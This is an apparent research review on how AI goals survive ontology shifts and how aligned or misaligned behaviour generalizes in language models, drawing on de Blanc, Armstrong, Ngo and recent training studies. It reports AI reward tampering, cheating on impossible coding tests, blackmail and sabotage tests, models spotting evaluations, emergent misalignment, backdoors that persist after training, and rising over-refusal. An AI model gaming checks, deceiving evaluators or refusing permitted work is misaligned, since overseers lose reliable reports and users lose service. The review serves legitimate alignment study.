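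An assistant can also go wrong by asking too often or by asking the wrong person. One that asked about every request would get the log case right but be useless at the front desk. Its questions on open cases therefore count in its favor only if it also handles routine cases without asking, including odd-looking ones such as the new insulin pump's log. How to score this is a matter of test design. The assistant also has to ask somebody neutral, which rules out the wearer who signed the release.

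Waiting is sometimes a decision in itself. A doctor in 1960 who left open the question of whether a patient on a ventilator was dead had to continue the treatment in the meantime. Suppose one of the implant's wearers is brought in unconscious, the surgeons need the log within the hour, and the other wearer objects by phone. The patient could die if the assistant withholds the log. The purposes behind the rule may be enough to settle this case, since few people would rank a stranger's privacy, or even a friend's, above the patient's survival. The assistant could release the log to the surgeons alone while the hospital argues about who controls it afterwards.

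## What happens to a goal when the picture of the world behind it is replaced?

The hospital's rule doesn't fit the shared memory implant, but the hospital can patch the rule for that one case. The problem is harder if the assistant changes how it describes every case, including ordinary records. After reading thousands of implant logs, it might start to sort records by streams of memory, which can have one wearer or several, or pass from one person to another. The rule about "that patient's consent" would then refer to something that the assistant's description of the world no longer contains.

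An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations it uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an ontological crisis, which occurs when an agent replaces its ontology but its goal is still defined in terms of the old one. Suppose a machine has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the machine switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them.

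De Blanc assumes the goal is a utility function, which gives a number to every state in the old ontology. The new ontology has different states, and the function gives them no numbers, not even zero. Until someone translates the function, the agent can't rank its plans.

You could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever theory the agent believes. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal, works this way. De Blanc rejects this solution because people want the agent to change the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. For example, the machine could satisfy such a goal by warming the thermometer.

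### Translating a goal from four squares to five

In De Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

Each model gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another (the matrices $T^x$, one for each action $x$) and what the sensors report in each state (the matrix $A$). The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The models have different states but the same actions and sensors, so the translation between them has to be based on those actions and sensors.

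The translation is a map $\phi$ that takes each new state $s$ to a probability distribution over old states $o$. The new state inherits the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U_0(o).$$

A second map, $\phi^{-1}$, goes from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse. De Blanc chooses both maps so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. To predict a move in the five-square corridor, you translate the agent's position into the old model, make the move there, and translate the result back. The maps should make this detour agree with the new model's own prediction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ measures the disagreement. If the new model is certain of an outcome and the detour gives that outcome probability $p$, the divergence is $-\ln p$. Adding up the disagreements for every state and action, for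 the sensors, and in both directions gives the quantity to minimize:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(De Blanc's printed formula has a slip in the two sensor terms, which this version corrects from the accompanying text.) A simple search program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. This was its best result in ten runs:

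| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility it inherits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should go to the new right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand on old square 3, new square 4 would have a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

The two models match less closely than this success suggests. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the five squares and moves right, which actually takes it to square 4. The detour gives square 4 a probability of only $0.503 \times 0.715 = 0.36$, and gives the right end 0.50. De Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old squares, which all return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but the new middle square returns to itself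 with a probability of only 0.28. The translation preserved the goal because the goal concerned an end of the corridor, which the sensors identify in both models.

### Where the translation fails

De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It works only for models with a finite list of states, and the computation becomes intractable when that list is long. It also assumes that the sensors, the actions and the length of a time step stay the same. De Blanc suggests that programmers could translate the goal into a family of possible ontologies before they switch the agent on, but someone would have to describe that family first.

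Matching the dynamics also can't preserve a distinction that doesn't affect the dynamics. Suppose the goal is for a locked box to contain a diamond rather than a glass copy, and no action in either model opens the box. Both possibilities then produce the same sensor readings whatever the agent does. Swapping them in the translation would leave the total disagreement unchanged, so the method could just as well assign the diamond's utility to the glass.

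The middle square points to a more basic problem. In the hospital, the natural translation of a shared log would be half "a record of the patient who signed" and half "a record of the patient who objected". If a permitted release is worth 1, a forbidden one −10 and withholding 0, releasing the log has an average utility of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-10) = -4.5$, so the assistant withholds it. Withholding may be sensible, but the reasoning is wrong. Averaging would make sense if the log belonged to one of the two patients and the assistant didn't know which, but the assistant knows all the facts, and the one-half measures how badly the old categories fit. The penalty of 10 also came from ordinary records, where nobody was considering what two wearers owe each other.

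### Features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and co-founder of the company Aligned AI, starts from the features behind a goal rather than from a complete model of the world. He uses "model splintering" to mean the breakdown of the features or concepts a goal is built on, and "concept extrapolation" to mean extending them sensibly past that breakdown. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a short primer, argues that an aligned AI would need this ability.

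The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* gives the example of an AI rewarded for happy pictures of faces. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so the AI has no reason to distinguish the expression from the word. Then it learns to change the text, and it can produce a gloomy face with "happy" written across it. The reward could now be for either a smiling face or the word "happy".

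People's loyalties can also come into conflict. Armstrong's talk *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This person might have been strongly committed to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia without ever having to rank them, until the country broke up.

Sometimes an old concept has one obvious successor. Energy in relativity isn't quite the same as energy in Newtonian physics, but the two are clearly continuous. The old concept of temperature has at least two successors: a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. A goal of keeping people "warm" could be reinterpreted in terms of either one. Armstrong suspects that physics makes extrapolation look easier than it is, partly because we may have forgotten the alternatives that physicists discarded.

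When a goal has several possible interpretations in the new picture of the world, Armstrong suggests combining them cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 100 on the first interpretation and 1 on the second, while another plan scores 40 on both. Adding the scores favours the first plan, 101 to 80. Adding their logarithms favours the second, 7.4 to 4.6, because a very low score on either interpretation counts heavily. Armstrong calls this a placeholder for a better method, and it doesn't work when the interpretations are direct opposites. For the implant's log, "any patient may consent" favours releasing it and "every patient must consent" favours refusing, and releasing only part of the log would not satisfy both.

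### From a repainted car to a new physics

Armstrong places all these changes on one continuum, from repainting a car, which obviously leaves it a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it may be quite unclear what to do. Armstrong's mathematical framework covers the whole range by comparing two models' predictions, much as de Blanc does. For instance, the ideal gas law follows statistically from a model of identical bouncing atoms, so moving to that model is a pure refinement. If the atoms are of different kinds, the old law is slightly wrong, and the new model corrects it as well as refining it. Armstrong doesn't know whether the framework is useful except as a thinking tool.

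The continuum is plausible as a scale of how hard it is to carry a goal across a change, but it treats two kinds of change as one. In CoinRun, the researchers moved the coin, and the agent's description of the game stayed the same. In de Blanc's corridor, there were five squares all along, and only the agent's description changed. An evaluator can cause the first kind of change by altering the input. The second requires a change in the model, through an explanation, further training or its own discoveries, and it can affect decisions about cases that haven't changed.

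### Trying it on digits and coins

Aligned AI began with image classification because it was easier. The company published a benchmark based on images of faces, in which a system has to detect that the facial expression and the text no longer match, then propose possible meanings of the reward. A person then chooses whether the reward referred to the expression or the text.

Counting the candidates turned out to be hard. For example, a training set might contain only pictures of a handwritten zero above another zero and a handwritten one above another one. People see two features that could be used to classify these pictures, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of either zero would also work, as would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong's team found that unlabelled pictures can narrow the choice. If the system sees many pictures of a zero over a one, the useful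 division is between top and bottom, but if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should divide them differently.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) gives a formal account of such methods, which look for several rules that all fit the training data, hoping that one also works elsewhere. Its "spurious ratio" measures how often a false rule agrees with the true one. The ratio is 1 if they always agree, 0.5 if the false rule carries no information about the true one, and 0 if they always disagree. For the hospital's "any" and "every" rules, the ratio is 1 on single-patient records. Adding shared records with mixed consent would lower the ratio and reveal that there are two rules, but without labels it wouldn't show which one the hospital wants.

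Aligned AI then tested its agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), on CoinRun. ACE explored levels where the coin had moved, and used them to separate "get the coin" from "go right" in its old training data. *CoinRun* reports that ACE solved the challenge with no new reward information. According to Fortune (2023), ACE needed 50 examples with the coin in different places, and Armstrong saw good progress with half as many. The company wanted a system to need no such examples and to work out the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data.

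This improves on Langosco and colleagues' remedy, which needed rewards in such levels. Somebody still had to supply the levels, though, and those levels already indicated which feature mattered. All three experiments are also close to the repainted car on Armstrong's continuum, since digits, faces and coins remained what they were. The experiments show that a system can detect that its goal was ambiguous, but not that it can carry a goal into a new ontology.

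### Which values survive better theories

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks what happens to values in general as ontologies improve. He proposes looking at whether people's values converge or diverge when restated in better concepts, and gives an invented example of each.

In the first example, an egoist cares only about their own future pleasure, and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. The philosopher Derek Parfit convinces both that personal identity is a matter of degree. Little changes for the utilitarian, but the egoist no longer has a single "future self" to care about and might reasonably start to care about people who are partly them, which would bring the two closer together. In the second example, two people both make sacrifices to avoid coercing others. They come to see their own minds as made up of parts that want different things,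 and must decide whether it counts as coercion when one part uses guilt to push the others around. Although they began with nearly the same value and accepted the same new theory, one decides that only coercing other people matters, while the other starts to go easier on themselves.

These examples depend on a standard for which restatements of a value are reasonable. You can always keep an old value by pretending to believe the old theory. For example, someone who no longer believed in souls could go on trying to save them. Ngo thinks most people would call that irrational, but acknowledges that our concepts of belief, value and rationality may also change.

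Some values may no longer pick out anything specific because the new category is too broad. If every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet, a principle of never betting seems impossible to follow. Someone who holds that principle can accept the theory and still distinguish a casino from a grocery shop, because they probably objected to the ruin and addiction. A value about everyday things can survive large changes in theory, just as people still cared about their friends after learning that friends are made of atoms.

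### Old values as cases of simpler ones

A mind might also reorganize its values without a new theory of physics forcing it to. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent starts to represent its old values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists did this with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Among values, the clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. The process involves a tradeoff between simplicity and conservatism, the preference for keeping one's existing values. Utilitarians give up a lot of conservatism, since they accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant.

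The same set of values can have several simpler generalizations. Ngo worries that an AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people. One that values obedience and human morality might try to do what people would want in some idealized setting. The hospital assistant might have learned to ask for signatures, withhold records from employers and let patients see their own files. It could come to see these as ways to protect people from disclosures they haven't agreed to, or to keep the hospital out of court. It would usually handle ordinary requests the same way in either case.

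Training can also narrow a value, a process Ngo calls value concretization. If an AI that values resources is trained further where money is the only resource, pursuing money gets as much reward as pursuing resources in general, and the broader value may disappear. The protective assistant might turn into the form-checker in a similar way. If it were trained on thousands of extra examples in which a matching signature always settles the question, both policies would get equal reward, and checking the form may be simpler.

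A commenter on Ngo's post objects that an agent has no reason to make such a change. If it cares about three things and finds one simple principle that generates them, it can use the principle as a shortcut and keep caring about the three things. The commenter adds that the human examples come from people doing moral philosophy, which is very different from training a neural network. Ngo replies that the old values are often too vague to keep. Someone with two conflicting rules has no way to decide between them, and a broader principle provides one.

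The reply is convincing for cases like the shared implant, where the assistant needs an answer that its old rules don't provide. It is less convincing as a forecast that systems will rewrite values that already work well, and Ngo agrees that the idea is speculative. The post's best evidence is an analogy with grokking, in which a network that has stopped improving on its training data suddenly generalizes much better after more training. But grokking is a change in skills, and it doesn't follow that values change in the same way.

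### Do capable learners end up with the same concepts?

A more hopeful argument is that most human concepts would survive because any capable learner would find them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A tree contains a vast number of molecules, but to predict whether it could damage your roof you need only a few facts about its height, weight and lean. Such summaries are useful to anyone who wants to predict the world, whatever they believe about molecules, so very different minds should arrive at roughly the same ones. Ngo similarly expects that even a superintelligence would have concepts at many levels. If so, human flourishing might remain a fairly simple thing for it to value.

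History gives this some support. In the interview, Armstrong says that the ancient Greek elements "air" and "fire" have no real successors in modern physics. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replies that people still talk about air and fire, and would mostly agree with the Greeks about which everyday things are air and which are fire.

Neural networks also provide evidence. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT found that the better language models are at predicting text, the more their representations resemble those of models trained on images. They measured resemblance by whether two models place the same items close together. Edamadaka and colleagues found that the best scientific models also represented familiar materials in much the same way, despite having different designs and training data.

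The evidence is weaker than it first appears. In Huh and colleagues' comparison, the highest score for language and image models was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well above chance but means that most of an item's nearest neighbours differed between the two models. Models can also agree because they miss the same things, as the scientific models did with large, unfamiliar molecules. A network can also drop whatever its task doesn't require, so the concepts it keeps depend on the task as well as on the world.

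Researchers often look for human concepts inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes built from false positives, with no examples of the concept itself, were only marginally worse at detecting it than normal probes. A normal probe for cars seemed to respond to vegetation and stretches of road. So an accurate probe for "consent" might be tracking signatures and letterheads, and its accuracy wouldn't establish that the network has the concept.

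Even if a system shares a concept with us, its goal may be about something else. Armstrong imagines an AI that learns about happiness from videos of happy people. "Videos of happy people" will always fit that training data best. Armstrong believes, but has not proved, that actual happy people would be among the next best candidates, far ahead of stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If that is right, natural abstractions would make the intended goal easy to find among a few candidates, but someone would still have to rule out the videos.

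The hypothesis is also least useful when the world changes. Armstrong argues that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear gap between humans and everything else, and that living Neanderthals would have made this much harder. Similarly, "patient" is a natural category because until now every set of memories has come with exactly one body. A capable learner in that world would surely find the category. The shared implant creates cases where memories and bodies no longer match one to one, so the most natural way to divide up the records may no longer be the one the consent rule depends on.

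### What would count for a language model

A language model can't have an ontological crisis in de Blanc's strict sense, because it has no explicit utility function over states. Its developers describe its goals in ordinary language, and training attaches habits of behaviour to the internal features it uses to recognize a situation. It also learned its concepts from people who held many different theories. It can explain phlogiston, souls and quantum fields in a single conversation and still use the word "patient" correctly. Better physics alone seems unlikely to make it misunderstand "consent".

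That removes the most dramatic version of the problem, but the words in the instructions still need interpreting, and the features can still change. A language model has undergone an ontology shift for a given decision if it now reaches that decision using different kinds of things and relations, and a term in its old rule no longer has a single counterpart among them. Learning that a new law requires written consent isn't such a shift, because every term keeps its counterpart. Explaining Aristotle's physics on request isn't one either, if the model goes back to its usual concepts when it makes a decision.

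The assistant that sorts records by streams of memory would qualify if it did so consistently. It would have to use streams to answer questions about copying, deleting and correcting records as well as releasing them, including for ordinary patients when nobody has mentioned an implant. A model that only repeats an explanation of streams from its prompt would probably fail on some of these questions. If the shift is real, the assistant has to choose whether "that patient" means whoever wears the device now or everyone whose experiences are in the stream.

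Such a shift could happen gradually in an AI system that does research for months and builds its own theory of a subject. It could also happen between one model and the next, because a new model trained on the same written principles may interpret them with different concepts. For example, if the new model takes "patient" to mean anyone whose memories a record contains, it will treat every single-patient record as its predecessor did, and the hospital will see no difference until someone asks for a shared log.

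## How far does aligned behaviour carry over in current models?

Some of the good behaviour that language models learn carries over to very different tasks. For example, rewarding a model for honest, careful answers about health has made it cheat less at programming. Other good behaviour barely carries over, and harmful behaviour can spread too.

### Reading about well-behaved AIs

Pretraining data includes a lot of text about AI, including fiction in which machines turn against people. A model might learn from this text how AIs are supposed to behave and start to behave that way itself, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. To test this, Cameron Tice and colleagues in 2026 trained some models on synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly and others on synthetic documents about AIs that behave well. The first group chose the aligned answer to multiple-choice questions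 about 60% of the time, compared with about 75% for the second.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tried this on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers added the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the good action, and another on 230,000 in which AIs choose the bad one. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

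The copy trained on documents about good AIs did best on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and even smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.

The seven chat tests were further from the documents the models had read. They covered blackmail, sabotage of safety checks, deception in real ChatGPT conversations and four other topics. On five tests, it made little difference whether the model had read about good or bad AIs. Reading about good AIs helped on the blackmail test, but reading about bad ones raised scores on a benchmark of difficult tradeoffs in fields such as health and law. Both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither set, so reading about alignment at all may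 have mattered more than how the AIs in the documents behaved. Or the documents may only have made the models better at recognizing tests.

In the agent tests, the models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming problems. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The multiple-choice questions were new examples of familiar stories, while the chat and agent tests changed the domain and the format. None of the tests required a new concept, yet the effect of the stories mostly disappeared. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may be too few and that other kinds of documents might work better, so the result doesn't rule out midtraining in general.

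### Rewarding good behaviour

Another OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded a model for its own good behaviour. The researchers used a language model to write conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good answer admits that the assistant can't verify it. The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations, then compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

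The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined by a statistically significant amount on three.

The researchers then added only conversations about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. On impossible programming problems, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model whose added conversations excluded health and science also improved on health tests.

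Some of the gain could come from extra caution. On the alignment tests, the model trained on all the fields refused 23.9% of requests, up from 13.2%, and in everyday chats refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But where neither model refused, the model with the added conversations still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. It also scored higher on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, though by a smaller margin, 3.6 points on average.

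A control experiment helps explain why this training carried over when the midtraining documents did not. The researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the fifteen traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. So the training had to reward the traits, and just encountering difficult moral situations was not enough.

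Timing may matter too. In the midtraining study, a long stage of reinforcement learning without any reward for alignment came between training on the documents and testing. In the other study, the reward for good traits continued until the end of training. The studies also used different material and different baselines, so we can't attribute the whole difference to any one factor.

It is also unclear how unrelated the domains are. According to the paper, its tests may share features with the training, such as a general tendency towards honesty. Inventing a medical study and faking a program's test results look very different, but both are dishonest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that behaviour can carry over to new domains where the same concepts apply, as they do when the hospital assistant moves to another hospital.

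Variety in training seems to help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents usually tuned their fixes on three to five benchmarks from different sources. For all ten failures, the top-ranked fix also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Most of the gains persisted in conversations of up to five turns and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Fixes tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize. Similarly, CoinRun agents learned to get the coin much more reliably once its position varied.

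### Harmful training spreads too

Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in music.

*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes emergent misalignment as one instance of a broader phenomenon, in which training on a narrow set of examples changes behaviour in unrelated contexts. In one experiment, described in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

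One explanation is that training has changed the character the model plays. According to the persona selection model, which Sam Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a few thousand examples of bad advice might then make the Assistant malicious, so that it also behaves badly elsewhere. This could also explain why rewarding honesty about health reduces cheating in code.

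*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that the spread is more limited than this suggests. The researchers fine-tuned six models on four harmful datasets, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 ordinary user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. They measured how far each prompt was from the harmful data in the original model's representation space. If $a$ is the model's activation for a prompt and $c$ is the average activation for the training prompts, the distance is

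$$1 - \cos(a, c),$$

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

GPT-5.4 then rated how harmful the answers were. Answers tended to be less harmful the further a prompt was from the training data (average rank correlation −0.73), and this pattern was almost absent before the harmful fine-tuning (−0.07). But the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so distance probably predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well than −0.73 suggests.

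The format of the training data also mattered. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, for example by turning a question about donating blood into a function that returned the same wrong answer. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Training on the code versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than training on the advice versions. The test questions were closer in form to requests for advice.

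If a single malicious character caused all of this, different harmful datasets should change a model's activations in similar ways. They did when the datasets had similar formats. In Olmo, the changes from harmful medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Telling a model to act evil also didn't produce the same pattern with distance on average, although results varied greatly between models. Different datasets might still select different malicious characters, so these results are stronger evidence against one universal "evil persona" than against personas in general.

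Distance was much less useful for predicting the effect of changes in wording. Adding random tokens to a question or paraphrasing it could dramatically change how harmful the answers were, but the correlation between harmfulness and distance was only −0.23 to 0.07. A direction fitted to predict harmful answers did better, at 0.33 to 0.75. An evaluator who asks the hospital assistant about the shared implant in just one way could therefore get a misleading answer.

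Something similar happens with political views. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on questions whose meaning was further from the training topics, though it still affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

Nobody has shown that good behaviour weakens with distance in the same way, but the beneficial-trait study suggests that good behaviour can limit the spread of bad behaviour. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on a general misalignment test, while the model trained on good traits lost 0.08. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, the protection could come from reinforcement learning in general.

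### Which values carry over to others

Training can also affect values that it doesn't target. Liu and colleagues tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate versions of four base models on each of 49 values, using two methods: teaching the model to prefer the response that better reflected the value, and supervised fine-tuning on examples of the value. They then evaluated every version on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

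The researchers wanted to predict, before training, which values would change together. Similarity between the values' descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual results. Comparing activations worked much better. For each value, the researchers averaged the model's activations while it processed responses that support the value, then subtracted the average for responses that oppose it. Similarity between these differences had a correlation of 0.45 with the results. A perfect predictor of this kind could have reached about 0.89, so much of the pattern remains unexplained.

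The difference between 0.05 and 0.45 matters to anyone writing a constitution, because two principles can sound alike even when training a model on one doesn't improve its behaviour on the other. Comparing written examples of the behaviour worked considerably better than comparing descriptions of it, even with the same text-comparison program.

The relationships between values were also very similar across the models (an average correlation of 0.84), so the models apparently learned a similar arrangement of values from their training data. This arrangement helped predict how robust the values were. Among 64 versions of one model, each trained on six values, those whose values had more similar activations kept to them better after the researchers inserted a contrary response into the conversation (a correlation of 0.43).

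The models could already recognize all these values. The experiment tested whether training on one value affects other familiar ones, and its scenarios sometimes combined these values in new ways. It didn't test whether a model can extend "respect people's privacy" to a record when nobody has settled whose privacy counts.

### When two lessons fit the same examples

In the hospital, checking forms and protecting patients lead to the same decisions except in unusual cases. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this kind of ambiguity. They showed a model a user's past choices, in which a moral value always occurred with a superficial preference, and then separated the two.

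| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices | Avoids harm, formal language (chosen) | Promotes justice, informal language |
| Test | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

In the test, the model had to predict the user's choice. Predicting option 1 would mean it had generalized from the value, and option 2 from the style. The benchmark combined eleven values with 20 pairs of superficial preferences in settings such as healthcare and finance.

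Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 followed the value 30% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and giving a model 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to 25%. Telling the models to generalize from the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

The models probably had trouble recognizing the values. They were good at telling the options apart when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options expressed, so their low scores may come partly from limited capability.

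It is also debatable whether following the style is a mistake. The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, as with "plus" and "quus", and someone may care more about formal language than about the difference between two moral principles. The models were also predicting a stranger's choice from a few examples in a prompt, which is different from acting on values learned in training. Still, the experiment shows that these models often picked up on the more visible pattern, as the form-checking assistant does. The new cases in the experiment combined familiar parts in a new way.

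Training can itself create ambiguity about which policy a model should follow. In a series of experiments, mostly with a large Qwen model, researchers trained on prompts where two policies give the same answer, then tested the model on prompts where they differ. In one experiment, every training prompt contained a tag telling the model to answer in English. The model obeyed language tags before this training, but after training on another model's answers, it replied in English even when the tag called for Spanish, although it had never been rewarded for disobeying a tag. When the training tags varied between English, French and German, the model followed the new Spanish tag.

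The results were hard to predict from case to case. Training a model to mention elephants didn't stop it from mentioning cats on request, but training it to mention plants did stop it from mentioning animals. With the languages reversed, a model trained on Spanish tags could still follow an English tag.

In the same way, further training on single-patient records could remove the hospital assistant's habit of asking the staff about shared ones.

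Conversely, bad behaviour can survive training that seems to have removed it. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* uses supervised fine-tuning to build models that approximate a mixture of policies, each with its own behaviour in different settings. Reinforcement learning then selects the policies that earn the most reward in the training setting. This doesn't have to change the policies themselves, so one that behaves well in training can still behave badly in another setting.

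*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that small regularities in an experiment, such as a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase, can teach a model to behave a certain way only when they are present. A researcher studying emergent misalignment might then conclude that a behaviour hasn't spread, when the test just lacks the cue that triggers it. Even a format change that looks trivial to people can therefore affect the measured result.

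### An earlier test with 69 shifts

*Generalization Analogies* (GENIES; Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) distinguished large changes between training and test data from informative ones. It tested reward models, which judge which of two responses is better, on 69 distribution shifts. Some shifts were meant to be extreme, such as training on programming and testing on history. Others were meant to reveal whether a model had learned a particular wrong lesson.

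To separate misplaced preferences from a lack of ability, the researchers trained a model on the original task, measured its accuracy on the new one, and divided that by the best accuracy it could reach when trained on the new task directly. They called this ratio elicitation. A model that scores 60% on a task where direct training could bring it to 80% has an elicitation of $0.6/0.8 = 75\%$.

Aligned behaviour carried over well across many extreme shifts. After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history, an elicitation of 87%. But the other tests showed that LLaMA-30B hadn't learned a general idea of following instructions. When a prompt mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying, the model often preferred the disobedient response. It also favoured common misconceptions, and it favoured accurate answers when the prompt asked for inaccurate ones.

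The model seemed to prefer responses that resembled ordinary internet text. Its choices matched the rule "pick the more predictable response" on 70% of test examples but were correct on only 66%. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on those designed to reveal whether a model had learned the wrong lesson.

The models in GENIES are several generations old, and reward models don't necessarily generalize like chatbots, but the GENIES design is still useful for judging newer results. A model that improves on 44 of 53 tests has improved broadly, but finding out what it learned also requires cases where the intended lesson and its likely substitutes would lead to different behaviour. The beneficial-trait study includes some of these cases, including impossible programming problems where a model can pass the tests only by cheating.

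### Does capability carry over further than alignment?

In many of these experiments, the model could do something in the new setting but didn't behave well there. Some researchers argue that we should expect this, for two main reasons.

Almost any training can improve general ability. A model that reasons better will do better at mathematics, programming and predicting text. Even a badly designed exercise can teach it something useful, such as how to find a loophole. Human values are a much narrower target. If the people who rate answers sometimes prefer flattery, a model can earn more reward by flattering them than by being sincere.

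The second is that experience corrects a model's errors of fact but not its errors of value. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems start with 2. When it uses this rule to design a bridge, its calculations will contradict each other, and it will have a reason to look for the mistake. If the model has instead learned to be nice to people but also to make them dependent on it, no calculation will fail. It may notice the habit, but whether it tries to change depends on what it already values.

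In the hospital, if an assistant misreads an implant's log, it may find that the dates contradict the patient's other records. If it understands the log but gives it to the wrong person, the dates can all be right. The other wearer may complain, but the complaint will change the assistant's behaviour only if the assistant already cares about such complaints or somebody uses them to retrain it.

Supporters of this argument often compare training to evolution, which gave people both abilities and desires that helped them have children. When adrenaline makes it harder to do a mathematics exam, people try to calm down, because they want to pass. But when contraception let people have sex without having children, they didn't try to bring their desires back in line with having children. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope objects that evolution could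 shape the brain only indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole AI system directly. His objection weakens the comparison with evolution, but the point about error correction doesn't depend on that comparison.

The opposing view is that a model already learns a lot about what people value in pretraining, because it has to predict human text full of promises, apologies, arguments about fairness and descriptions of kind and cruel people. Post-training can then select a decent character that the model already knows how to imitate, rather than build good values from nothing. That character will react reasonably to many situations the developers never included in training. It might even correct its own faults. If it cares about honesty, for example, it has a reason to stop flattering people once it notices that it does.

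The other side replies that this only works if training has selected the decent character, and not one that flatters in a way the raters liked. So the two sides disagree largely about how close current training gets to the intended values. Reflection could make a model better if training gets close enough, but could otherwise make it pursue the wrong thing more consistently.

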